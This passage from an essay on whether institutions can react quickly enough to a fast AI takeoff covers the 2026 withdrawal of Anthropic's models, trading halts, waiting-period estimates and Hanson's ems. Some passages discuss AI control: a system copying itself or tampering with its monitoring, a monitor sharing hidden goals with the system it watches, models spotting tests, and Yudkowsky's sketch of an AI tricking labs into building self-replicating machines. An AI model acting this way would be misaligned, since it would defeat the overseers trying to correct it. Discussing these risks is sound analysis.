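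The slowest stage was recognising the problem. The government declared a public health emergency on 31 January, 48 days before senators introduced the bill. Congress passed two smaller measures in the meantime, but most members didn't see the need for such a large relief bill until businesses began to close. Once nearly everyone agreed on the danger, Congress took about a week to pass the bill.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

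In June 2026 the US government acted against an AI model within days of its release. Anthropic released the model, Fable 5, to the public on Tuesday 9 June. Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the White House on Thursday that users could bypass the model's safeguards. Senior officials met on Friday morning. The administration spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, then imposed export controls.

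Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. The order barred foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for all customers. It had disabled them by shortly after midnight, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

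The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review of the national security concerns, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Customers began to regain access the next day, 19 days after the order.

The table compares this response with the others. The "notice" stage ends when officials or developers begin a specific response, "decide" ends with a binding decision, and "act" ends when the decision starts to have its intended effect.

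| Response | Time to notice | Time to decide | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 14 months, from white paper to proposal | 37 months, from proposal to final adoption | 26 months, from adoption to enforcement of the general-purpose rules |
| First US Covid vaccine | 13 days, from first reports to first design | 11 months, from first design to authorisation | 3 days, from authorisation to first public doses |
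| US relief law | 48 days, from health emergency to bill | 8 days, from bill to signature | 15 days, from signature to first payments |
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models | 2 days, from release to warning | About 1 day, from warning to order | Hours, from order to shutdown |

The first column depends heavily on when we start counting. In April, Anthropic announced the abilities of an earlier Mythos model, and officials had been worried since then about AI models that could break into computer systems. The White House issued an executive order on AI security on 2 June. Counting from April, the government took about two months to notice the danger and prepare for it, and the one-day decision came at the end of that period. According to a source of Cai and Haslett's, Jassy gave Amazon's warning in response to the administration's request for feedback.

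The June order was also easy to carry out. It applied to one company, which controlled the models on its own computers and obeyed within hours. The same order would have done little against a model that its developer had already published for anyone to download. The CARES Act and the vaccine required people to distribute money and doses, which took longer than switching off models.

Still, the order is strong evidence against the claim that governments always need months to respond. It was much quicker than the three-week emergency order in the earlier timing example. Anyone who bases a fast-takeoff argument on slow institutions has to explain why a government couldn't do this again, or why it wouldn't help.

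### Acting fast on poor evidence

A fast reaction might not help, partly because a quick decision may be wrong. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. The company had reviewed a demonstration of the bypass and said it revealed only a few minor software weaknesses, all already known. Other public models could find the same weaknesses without any bypass.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight but calls this decision arbitrary. Officials had no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for when a model was too dangerous to release. They had also long been disputing military uses of Anthropic's models with the company, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether they were acting from fear or hostility. The government may have had better evidence than it disclosed,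 but if so, no one else could check it.

Officials saved time by using existing export controls instead of waiting for Congress to pass a new law, though Congress had not designed those controls to decide which models Americans could use. As the legal site Just Security points out, the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory permit system for AI without authority from an existing statute or a new law. Courts would have stopped it from trying.

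### Rules that act without deliberation

Even a response within a day is far too slow for some machine-speed events. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. At 2:32 pm an investment firm started an automated programme to sell $4.1 billion of futures, contracts whose value follows the share index. The programme sold at a rate based on recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the programme sold even faster.

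In 14 seconds, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. At 2:45:28 pm an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. Many individual shares kept falling for several more minutes, and some sold for a penny.

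No official had time to study the market, call a meeting and order a pause. The exchange's staff had made that decision earlier, when they wrote the rule. The pause worked even though nobody yet understood what was happening. Regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation of the crash, and American prosecutors took nearly five years to charge a trader near London with having contributed to it by placing fake orders.

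The other automatic rules were too weak. Regulators had introduced market-wide halts after the crash of 1987, but these required a fall of at least 10 percent, and the Dow Jones index fell by about 9 percent at its lowest point. After 2:30 pm, even a 10 percent fall would not have stopped trading. On 10 June, five weeks after the flash crash, the Securities and Exchange Commission approved five-minute trading pauses for large companies' shares that moved 10 percent within five minutes. It later replaced these with limits on how far a share's price could move, and lowered the first threshold for a market-wide halt to 7 percent. The 7 percent halt stopped trading four times in March 2020, for 15 minutes each time.

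Automatic rules for halting trading have also made market turmoil worse. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 trading pauses in individual shares and funds left traders unable to work out what some of the funds were worth. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the rest of the day if they fell 7 percent. Investors who feared being locked in rushed to sell before the threshold was reached, and the rule closed the markets on two of its first four trading days. The authorities then suspended it.

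A similar rule for AI might stop a training run within seconds if the system tried to copy itself or interfere with its monitoring, and staff could decide later whether to restart it. The rule would cover only dangers people had anticipated, and it would need protection from the AI. The exchange's pause worked partly because every order had to pass through its computers and no trading program could switch the pause off.

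### A six-week delay that saves three days

A fast response also helps little if it hardly changes what happens next. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, though no incident had prompted the delay. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, when a model learns general patterns from a huge amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay will last at least six weeks, until January, so that the company can improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

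Anthropic's six-week delay of its latest frontier model was an impressively early reaction, because the company acted before any disaster and without waiting for a law. Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the company's progress by January.

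But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the six-week pause to slow AI's capabilities very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the group's model, the median delay in dangerous capabilities is only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small mainly because staff can still run smaller experiments, improve existing models and prepare better methods for the large run when it starts.

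The model measures only one benefit. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to stop someone from stealing its weights, or to find a serious flaw in its alignment methods, the delay could be very valuable even though dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise. The estimate still shows that we can't judge a response by how long it lasts.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also suggests legislation to limit how fast AI can be used to improve AI. One limit would require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to build its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The wait would add a slow step to a loop that might otherwise run very fast, as delayed neutrons did in Fermi's reactor.

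| Measure | Modelled delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week pause in pretraining one model | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60-to-90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months for full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months for automation of nearly all white-collar work |

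These are Lifland's median estimates, which assume that the waits continue throughout the takeoff. He stresses that those for the longer wait are very uncertain. A 14-day wait achieves more than a six-week pause because it recurs with each model and slows the feedback between AI and AI research.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's latest takeoff model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Researchers lose little because they can keep using the best AI model that has already completed its wait, which is only slightly worse than the newest. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposal wouldn't provide the extra year or two Amodei had hoped for. Their results agree with Lifland's, but both come from the same group's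 modelling, so an error in that modelling could affect both.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He believes no single country could safely slow down for that long, because America's lead over China is much shorter. He therefore wants governments to negotiate an international slowdown, which rivals would have to accept. Such negotiations can finish quickly after long preparation. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on a ban on most nuclear tests in less than two weeks, but their governments had been discussing a test ban for years, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them only nine months earlier.

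### Whether emergency speed can last

A government that acts quickly at first may not be able to keep doing so. Congress passed four Covid relief laws in the seven weeks from 6 March to 24 April 2020. It then took eight months to pass the next large one, while the two parties disagreed about how much to spend and who should get the money. The danger was still urgent during that time, and by December the pandemic was killing more Americans each day than it had in April.

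If a fast AI takeoff made ten times as much happen each year, the kind of crisis that now comes once a year would come about every five weeks. Congress might manage the first one or two by dropping other business. By the fifth, ordinary work would have piled up, courts would be hearing challenges to the first emergency measures, and voters might no longer believe that each new crisis was exceptional.

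Governments can keep reacting quickly by making their emergency response routine. Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad release 12 days later, on 8 July. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these events have given the government an informal power to approve new models, even though the executive order of 2 June disclaimed any mandatory licence. By August the administration had reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for developers. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished in October, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

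Routine approval of this kind is faster than passing a law for each model, and it can continue for years. But it depends on companies cooperating and on the president choosing to keep using the power. A company that sued might win, and a new president might abandon the practice.

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the government a clear power to restrict a model temporarily. The government would have to disclose each use of the power, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress might also be able to overrule it. Officials could then act first and justify their decision afterwards. Similarly, an American federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order normally expires within 14 days. The short limit makes it safer to act on incomplete evidence, because a mistake doesn't last long.

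Companies also find precautions hard to sustain. A developer can delay one model more easily than every model, because each delay gives rivals a chance to catch up. Amodei prefers laws that apply to the whole industry. Until such laws exist, Anthropic can drop its 14-day wait whenever it decides the disadvantages are too great.

### Whether fast action needs an agreed alarm

The quickest responses all followed a signal that the people in charge were ready to accept. The stock exchange had a rule tied to a specific number. In March 2020 members of Congress could see closed businesses and full hospitals in their own districts. In June 2026 the White House accepted Amazon's warning but Anthropic didn't, so officials spent the next day arguing with the company before they resorted to an order. A signal that both had agreed on beforehand would have prevented most of that delay.

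Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. Some frameworks contain "if-then" commitments, such as a promise to add stronger safeguards if a model passes a particular test of dangerous ability. Most of these arrangements remain voluntary.

A good trigger is much harder to find for AI than for a stock market. Everyone can see a 7 percent fall in share prices, whereas a dangerous ability shows up only if somebody tests for it properly. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous model might pass. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is easier to check, but it measures how much computing a developer used rather than what the model can do.

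A sensitive test will also flag some safe models. Suppose officials test 20 safe models a month and the test wrongly flags 1 percent of them. They would get 2.4 false alarms a year, or 24 if developers produced ten times as many models. If each false alarm took a model away from its users for 19 days, as in June, companies would soon demand a weaker test. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but catch some dangerous models later or not at all.

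Officials could partly avoid this trade-off by responding mildly to the first alarm. For example, a suspicious test result might trigger a two-day pause and a second test, and only a second bad result would lead to a longer halt. The exchange's five-second pause was useful in the same way, because it disrupted trading so little that nobody needed to be sure it was justified.

Another option is to require a waiting period for every significantly better model, even if no one has seen a sign of danger. The developer could use the time to look for one. Officials would still have to decide which models counted as significantly better and whether the findings justified a longer wait. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid such disputed judgements while the science of assessing risk is so immature. He still supports giving the government the power to block models, because he trusts companies even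 less to weigh the risks of their own work in the public's interest.

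## Whether AI can speed up institutions

Officials will have AI too, which is the best reason to doubt that people will keep reacting as slowly as they do now. A regulator could use AI to read every incident report on the day it came in, and a ministry could have a draft law by the next morning. But if institutions and AI progress speed up by the same factor, an institution that reacts too late today will still react too late. It has to speed up by a larger factor than AI progress does, and AI helps much more with some parts of a reaction than with others.

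### Noticing a danger

Much of the work of noticing a danger is reading and comparing reports, which AI does quickly and cheaply. AI can also make predictions. The forecasting site Metaculus runs a tournament in which AI bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. The bots had been 8.9 points behind at the end of 2024 and 20.03 behind in the second quarter of 2025.

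The Forecasting Research Institute separately compares AI models with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of prediction. Its July 2026 article *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion.

A good bot can update thousands of forecasts every morning, which no team of professionals could do. But an agency would have to know which bots to trust. A team of all 274 bots in the Metaculus tournament finished 12.08 points behind the professionals, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

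The tournament questions are also easier to score than those a government would most want to ask. A typical one is how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, and the answer is public within months. Forecasters can't build a similar track record on whether new AI systems are hiding what they can do, because the answer may never become known, or may become known only once. If the forecaster is an AI from the same developer, it may share the fault it is supposed to detect.

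Officials then have to believe the warning. Forethought says they could already get better advice by listening to impartial experts, yet they choose advisers largely for personal acquaintance, loyalty and ideology. It also suggests that once AI can argue convincingly for anything, people may become more suspicious of all arguments, including sound ones. But in one experiment that Forethought cites, short conversations with the AI model GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in various conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted for a couple of months. AI might therefore persuade some legislators who would otherwise wait for the growth figures, but others could also use it to persuade them to keep waiting.

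### Deciding what to do

AI can help institutions prepare decisions faster. It can draft a bill, estimate its effects and look for a compromise between opposing sides. Forethought suggests AI negotiators could reach agreements that rivals can't reach themselves. Each side would tell its negotiator secrets it would never tell the other side, and the negotiators would report only the final deal and delete everything else. That might save months of bargaining.

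Even if an AI judged the deal for them, the rivals would still have to accept it. If an AI predicts the effects of a law better than any official can, insisting on the official's prediction only adds delay and error. But even if an AI knew exactly how every member of a parliament would vote, the law would lack the parliament's approval until the members had voted.

Some delays exist so that people can object, such as the FDA's 15 days' notice of meetings and the months in which the European Parliament can reject a new threshold under the AI Act. With AI, a small campaign group could get a detailed analysis of a proposed rule in an hour, so legislators could probably shorten some of these periods without stopping anyone from objecting. They couldn't shorten them to minutes, because people still need time to read, think and talk to one another. Forethought expects that to remain true even when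 superintelligent advisers are available. It also notes that political terms usually last years, so voters may have no chance to replace their leaders during a short takeoff.

### Carrying it out

The PHP emergency of October 2026 shows how AI can speed up a response and where people still hold it back. A large share of the world's websites run on PHP, a programming language. Security researchers using AI to check its code found two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run programs on a server without logging in. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that, according to OpenAI, AI found the flaws before attackers did.

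PHP's maintainers released fixes on 21 October. *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) explains that details of the flaws had leaked before the researchers' planned announcement date. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempted attack came on 17 October and that mass activity began shortly after the fixes appeared.

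The feared disaster did not follow. As of 26 October, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no reports of widespread successful attacks. One researcher had recorded 35 break-ins, but these were on decoy servers he had deliberately made easy to attack. Three days later, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) described real break-ins on 24 firewalls, found by the security company Dream. Most of them had been attacked on 23 and 24 October.

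By then the fixes had been available for two or three days. A fix protects nobody until someone installs it, and installation was slow, partly for mundane reasons. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), people who ran servers spent the day working out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the fix and how to tell that it had worked. The US government gave its agencies until 29 October, eight days after the release, to install the fixes. AI could do much of this work too, if organisations let it inspect and change their systems.

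The attackers also had AI. Dream found traces of an AI coding tool and two Chinese AI models in the firewall campaign, in which the attackers narrowed a list of about 19,000 devices to 240 targets. So AI can shorten both the reaction lag and the time available to react in the same emergency. Fast patching also doesn't deserve all the credit for the mild outcome. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, judged the flaws harder to exploit than expected. A pair of flaws that was easier to exploit might have caused far more damage before the fixes reached most servers.

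Rushing can also cause failures. In November a series of outages hit American companies and government bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA). *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the NSA and some banks blamed hurried repairs of flaws that AI had found. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) also warns that the race to patch systems before hackers reach them can cause new faults. The Trump administration said it had no sign that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them.

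Installing patches faster is risky if it means skipping tests. Suppose that 1 patch in 50 would cause an outage and that two weeks of testing catches nine out of ten of the bad ones. An agency that installs 100 patches a month would then have an outage about once every five months. Without the tests it would have two a month, and if AI found ten times as many flaws and the agency patched them all untested, it would have 20 a month. Faster automatic testing could remove much of this conflict between speed and care, but somebody has to build the tests before the number of patches surges.

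### What a human decision costs in time

The three-week emergency order from the earlier timing example illustrates how much such help could speed up a response. Suppose officials need ten days to notice and investigate the danger, seven to decide and four to carry out the order. The warning window is again 12 months at the starting speed of AI progress. The last column gives the speed of progress, as a multiple of the starting speed, above which the order would come too late.

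| Help from AI | Notice | Decide | Act | Total | Too late beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 days | 7 days | 4 days | 21 days | 17 times |
| Noticing and acting 10 times as fast | 1 day | 7 days | 0.4 days | 8.4 days | 43 times |
| Noticing and acting instant | 0 | 7 days | 0 | 7 days | 52 times |
| Everything 10 times as fast | 1 day | 0.7 days | 0.4 days | 2.1 days | 174 times |

AI that makes noticing and acting ten times as fast helps a lot, but making them instant adds little more, because the seven days of deliberation remain. Speeding up the decision tenfold as well makes a much bigger difference, but it would require officials to decide in about 17 hours, somewhat less time than the Trump administration took to act against Anthropic's models.

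If the takeoff is faster still, even brief human deliberation may take too long. Automatic rules like trading halts would help only with dangers that somebody had foreseen. Decisions about unforeseen dangers would have to come from a mind that works faster than ours.

### Hanson's fast society

The economist Robin Hanson, who has thought in detail about a society run by such minds, debated Yudkowsky in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to improve itself and leave everyone else behind. Hanson replied that abilities usually grow because many people and firms trade with and copy one another. World output had doubled roughly every thousand years among farmers and about every fifteen years since industry spread, and he thought the next economy might double in weeks or months. But he expected firms, markets and laws to speed up along with the rest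 of the economy, so no single project would get far enough ahead to take over.

His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes one such economy. An em is a computer emulation of a particular person's brain. Hanson expects a typical em to think about a thousand times as fast as a human, and the em economy to double about every month. Ems would do nearly all the work, including management and government. At that speed, a legislature that needed three years of its own time to pass a statute would finish in about 26 hours, and a four-year term of office would last about 35 hours.

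If police, judges and regulators think as fast as the minds they supervise, their society can respond to a dangerous em or AI about as well as ours responds to a dangerous person. This is a serious objection to treating institutional speed as fixed. Hanson even expects em managers to run faster than their subordinates, which would help them keep track of the work.

If a human voter took a weekend to consider a proposal, about five and a half years would pass for a typical em. The ems could wait, which would slow their government to human speed, or go ahead without the human vote. Hanson expects them to go ahead. In his account, humans retire and live on investments in the em economy, and those with no savings, insurance or charity may starve. The em era might last only a year or two by the calendar, but a typical em would experience a thousand years or more in that time.

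Hanson suggests that humans would have some protection because ems would rely on property law to keep the peace among themselves, which would give them a reason not to weaken it by robbing humans. But that law would have to last for a thousand years or more of em experience, and protect owners who did no useful work and were too slow to defend themselves in court.

Whether this counts as loss of control depends partly on whether ems are people. They would remember human lives and have human feelings, so someone could reasonably say that people were still in charge. It is much harder to say that about a government run by AI systems whose goals came from training. Hanson's argument therefore shows that a society can keep up with fast machines, but that alone would not keep people in control.

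### Removing the human decision

The surest way to remove human delay is to let AI make the decisions. Governments might try to avoid this by requiring a person to approve whatever an AI proposes. An official working eight hours a day could spend about five minutes on each proposal if there were 100 a day, 29 seconds if there were 1,000, and three seconds if there were 10,000. These would still legally be human decisions, but the official could do little except agree.

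Letting AI act first and having people review the action later may work better, at least when they can undo it. For example, an AI monitor could pause suspicious training runs, since a mistaken pause wastes only some computing time. The same arrangement would be reckless for launching a weapon or publishing a model's weights, because a later review could not reverse either.

Speed can matter for irreversible actions as well as reversible ones. For example, a government facing a rival's automated weapons may want its own to fire without waiting for permission. Giving a monitor the power to pause a system is also safe only if the monitor is reliable. If it has the same hidden goals as the system it watches, faster monitoring doesn't protect people and may make them less careful.

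### The dispute of November 2026

The leaders of the main AI companies argued publicly over this trade-off in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Their reasoning resembles the case for self-driving cars. They think that once an AI demonstrably prevents disasters or cures diseases better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical.

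Mills also quoted earlier remarks by Amodei, who had said in February that people would really want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, though society would need time to adapt. Amodei also argued that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy if its adversaries deployed them first. But he added that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

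Other leaders, without naming Anthropic, objected to a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a handover of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

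Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He argued that an autocracy might also decide faster, but that its speed would not justify it. He accused Axios of confusing letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Anthropic said it trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

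He also accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control and agency" without changing what they were building. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with that criticism.

The stated positions are closer than they seem. Everyone quoted says that people should stay in charge, and their companies all sell AI that does more and more work without supervision. None of them gives a test for telling a task from an act of government. Driving a car is plainly a task. Shutting down a data centre might look like a task to the engineer responsible, but to the thousands of businesses that use it, it is much closer to an act of government. In an emergency there would be strong pressure to call the shutdown a task, because an AI could then do it at once.

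The comparison with self-driving cars is also weakest for the decisions where speed matters most, such as how to respond when an AI tries to escape. Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers over many millions of miles. Nobody has a similar record for AI systems making those decisions, and nobody can safely collect one by trial and error. Such statistical evidence may never exist, and anyone who hands the decisions to AI without it will be relying on something weaker.

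### Preparing before progress accelerates

In Forethought's paper, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that institutions should improve before AI progress accelerates. A common objection is that we should concentrate on aligning superintelligence and then let it solve our other problems. They reply that some problems will arrive before an AI capable of solving them. For instance, a group could use moderately capable AI to seize a government, and would then own the better AI that came later.

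Other opportunities disappear once people know who is winning. Before a race to superintelligence is decided, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's future power and resources to a 20 percent chance of all of it. Afterwards the winner would have no such reason to share, so negotiating faster at that point wouldn't help.

Some of their proposals would directly shorten the reaction lag. They want developers to build AI tools that check claims, make forecasts and advise officials, and governments to start using them early. When they wrote in March 2025, British and American civil servants doing sensitive work could not easily use the best publicly available AI models. Governments could change their purchasing rules, agree on confidentiality terms with developers and train staff before a crisis. They could also agree on a trigger that marks the start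 of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Officials would then spend less time arguing over whether it had begun, though they would still need a way to measure AI's share of the work.

These preparations also preserve more human choice than a handover during an emergency would. People can spend two years debating which actions an AI monitor may take, even if the monitor later acts within a second. They can't foresee everything, but they can decide in advance who will be responsible when something unexpected happens.

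### Whether the tools would arrive in time

For AI to help governments respond to a dangerous system, a useful tool has to exist before the danger does, and governments have to adopt it in time. Suppose AI becomes a competent policy adviser in year 0 and a dangerous system appears in year 2. A government that takes three years to approve the adviser gets it a year too late, while one that takes a year has another year to learn how to use it. Although slow adoption elsewhere in the economy can offer some protection, a regulator that is slow to adopt AI just works more slowly.

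The evidence that AI can help institutions notice problems faster is fairly encouraging. AI already forecasts about as well as professionals on questions with clear answers, and it found the PHP flaws before any mass attack. There is no comparable evidence that it can speed up decisions. Nobody has shown that AI advice helps a divided legislature reach a sound agreement much faster, which is the stage at which time ran out in the earlier example.

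Developers also have a head start. They can use a new model as soon as it works, while a government may have to wait for its release, a security review and a contract. As with rival developers, a fixed delay creates a larger gap when capability doubles faster. If each doubling takes nine days, a three-month delay puts the government about ten doublings behind, or roughly a thousandfold.

A regulator doesn't always need an AI as capable as the developer's, since checking a result can be much easier than producing it, but access to one would still help. A law could let a regulator's staff use each new model, under strict security, on the same day as the developer's own researchers. The staff would need to practice with older models first, because they could not gain months of experience in an afternoon, even with the newest model.

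## Whether slow human processes would hold an AI back

Slow institutions could protect people as well as endanger them. An AI that needs permits, deliveries or laboratory results has to wait for them, and one that designs a power station overnight still needs land, concrete and a grid connection. So anyone who argues that people would be too slow to stop an AI has to explain why the same slowness wouldn't hold back the AI.

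Suppose that people notice an AI's dangerous plan just as the AI begins to carry it out. The plan needs E months of physical work, such as experiments and construction, and then A months of approvals. People need L months to react. If we ignore the AI's thinking time, people are in time when

L < E + A

If every institution becomes s times as fast, reactions and approvals both take less time, but cells and concrete don't speed up:

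L / s < E + A / s

The table uses invented numbers.

| Institutional speed | Reaction lag | Physical work | Approvals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 24 months | 6 months | 12 months | People are 6 months late |
| Twice as fast | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months | Both finish together |
| Three times as fast | 8 months | 6 months | 4 months | People are 2 months early |

Faster institutions help in this example because the physical work takes as long as before. If the plan were purely digital and E were close to zero, faster institutions would shorten reactions and approvals together, so people who react too late now would still be too late. And if the AI could avoid the approvals, people would have only the six months of physical work in which to react, a quarter of the time they now need. Whether people could react in time therefore depends heavily on how much physical work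 a dangerous plan involves and whether an AI would wait for permission.

### Yudkowsky's fast tools and Kelly's reply

Yudkowsky (2008) expected a fast mind to begin by getting tools that work closer to its own speed. His main example was molecular nanotechnology, tiny machines that build things molecule by molecule and can copy themselves.

He imagined an AI that learns to predict how proteins fold, orders custom molecules from commercial laboratories, and gets someone to mix them, by payment or trickery. The molecules form a crude machine, which builds a better one, and so on. He thought this might take about a week, much of it spent waiting for laboratories and couriers. After that, the AI would no longer need human services.

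Yudkowsky didn't claim that this particular route would work. He compared the AI to an attacker who combines several minor weaknesses to take over a computer system, and who tries another combination if one fails.

The route depends only on people who already work quickly. A company that sells proteins by post can fill an order without consulting a legislature. An AI can look for the fastest service available anywhere, whereas a government that wants to stop it usually has to follow its own legal procedures. The average speed of human institutions may therefore be a poor guide to how long an AI would have to wait.

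The technology writer Kevin Kelly rejected a very similar scenario in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog, The Technium. He uses "thinkism" to mean the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems. He imagined people recognising a smarter-than-human AI on the web one day in 2045, and said "not much" would happen the next day.

Kelly argued that nobody can work out how cells age from the published research alone, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Getting them requires experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A computer can simulate a cell faster than real time, but researchers then have to check the simulation against real cells, which still develop at their normal speed. Kelly expected AI to speed up science, perhaps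 by a lot, but he didn't expect instant discoveries in its first day or even its first year.

Protein folding has since provided a partial test of Kelly's argument. In 2020 AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. It had learned from roughly 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out over about fifty years, so Kelly was right that experiments were essential. But those experiments were already done, and AlphaFold could predict the shapes of proteins that nobody had examined without waiting for new laboratory work. Kelly's argument applies only where existing data aren't enough, and it is hard to know in advance where that is.

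Predicting the shape of a protein is much easier than building a general-purpose molecular machine. In *For FAI*, a forum discussion of whether nanotechnology is a good example to use, one commenter who designs new arrangements of atoms for a living doubts that intelligence is all we lack to make such a machine from a few bottles of chemicals. The equations that describe atoms become far harder to solve as the number of particles grows. The commenter compares the task to making any Lego structure you like by shaking a large bin of bricks while blindfolded.

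The first machines would also have to multiply, because a few vials of protein wouldn't defeat an army. If they weighed a millionth of a gram in total and doubled every day, they would reach 1,000 tonnes in about 50 days, given enough energy and raw material. If they doubled every month, they would need more than four years, which is long enough that somebody would probably notice.

Kelly's objection makes a one-week route look very unlikely, but it doesn't establish the shortest time an AI would need, because the AI could choose a plan that required few new experiments or only quick ones. Curing ageing is a poor comparison because nobody can shorten the time it takes to observe a human life.

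### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that AI's effects will arrive slowly. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as gradually, over several decades. They divide the process into stages, each with its own limits on how fast it can go.

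| Stage | What happens | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new AI methods and more capable models | Limited computing power, and a habit of crowding around the same few ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn the models into products | Products must work reliably in real conditions, and much of the knowledge they need is unwritten |
| Adoption | People and firms decide to use the products | Users have to change their habits and learn what can go wrong |
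| Diffusion | Use spreads through the economy | Organisations, laws and social norms have to change |

The gap between a capable model and a reliable product can be very large. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself to beat any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in harder conditions and so collect better data. But that loop took more than two decades because a crash, unlike a lost chess game, can kill someone.

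People may also be slow to use a product that is already available. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. In a later article, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that almost a year after ChatGPT got "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose them on a given day.

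Reorganising work around a new technology takes longest. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, factory owners gained surprisingly little from electricity. The large gains came after they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they trained and managed workers.

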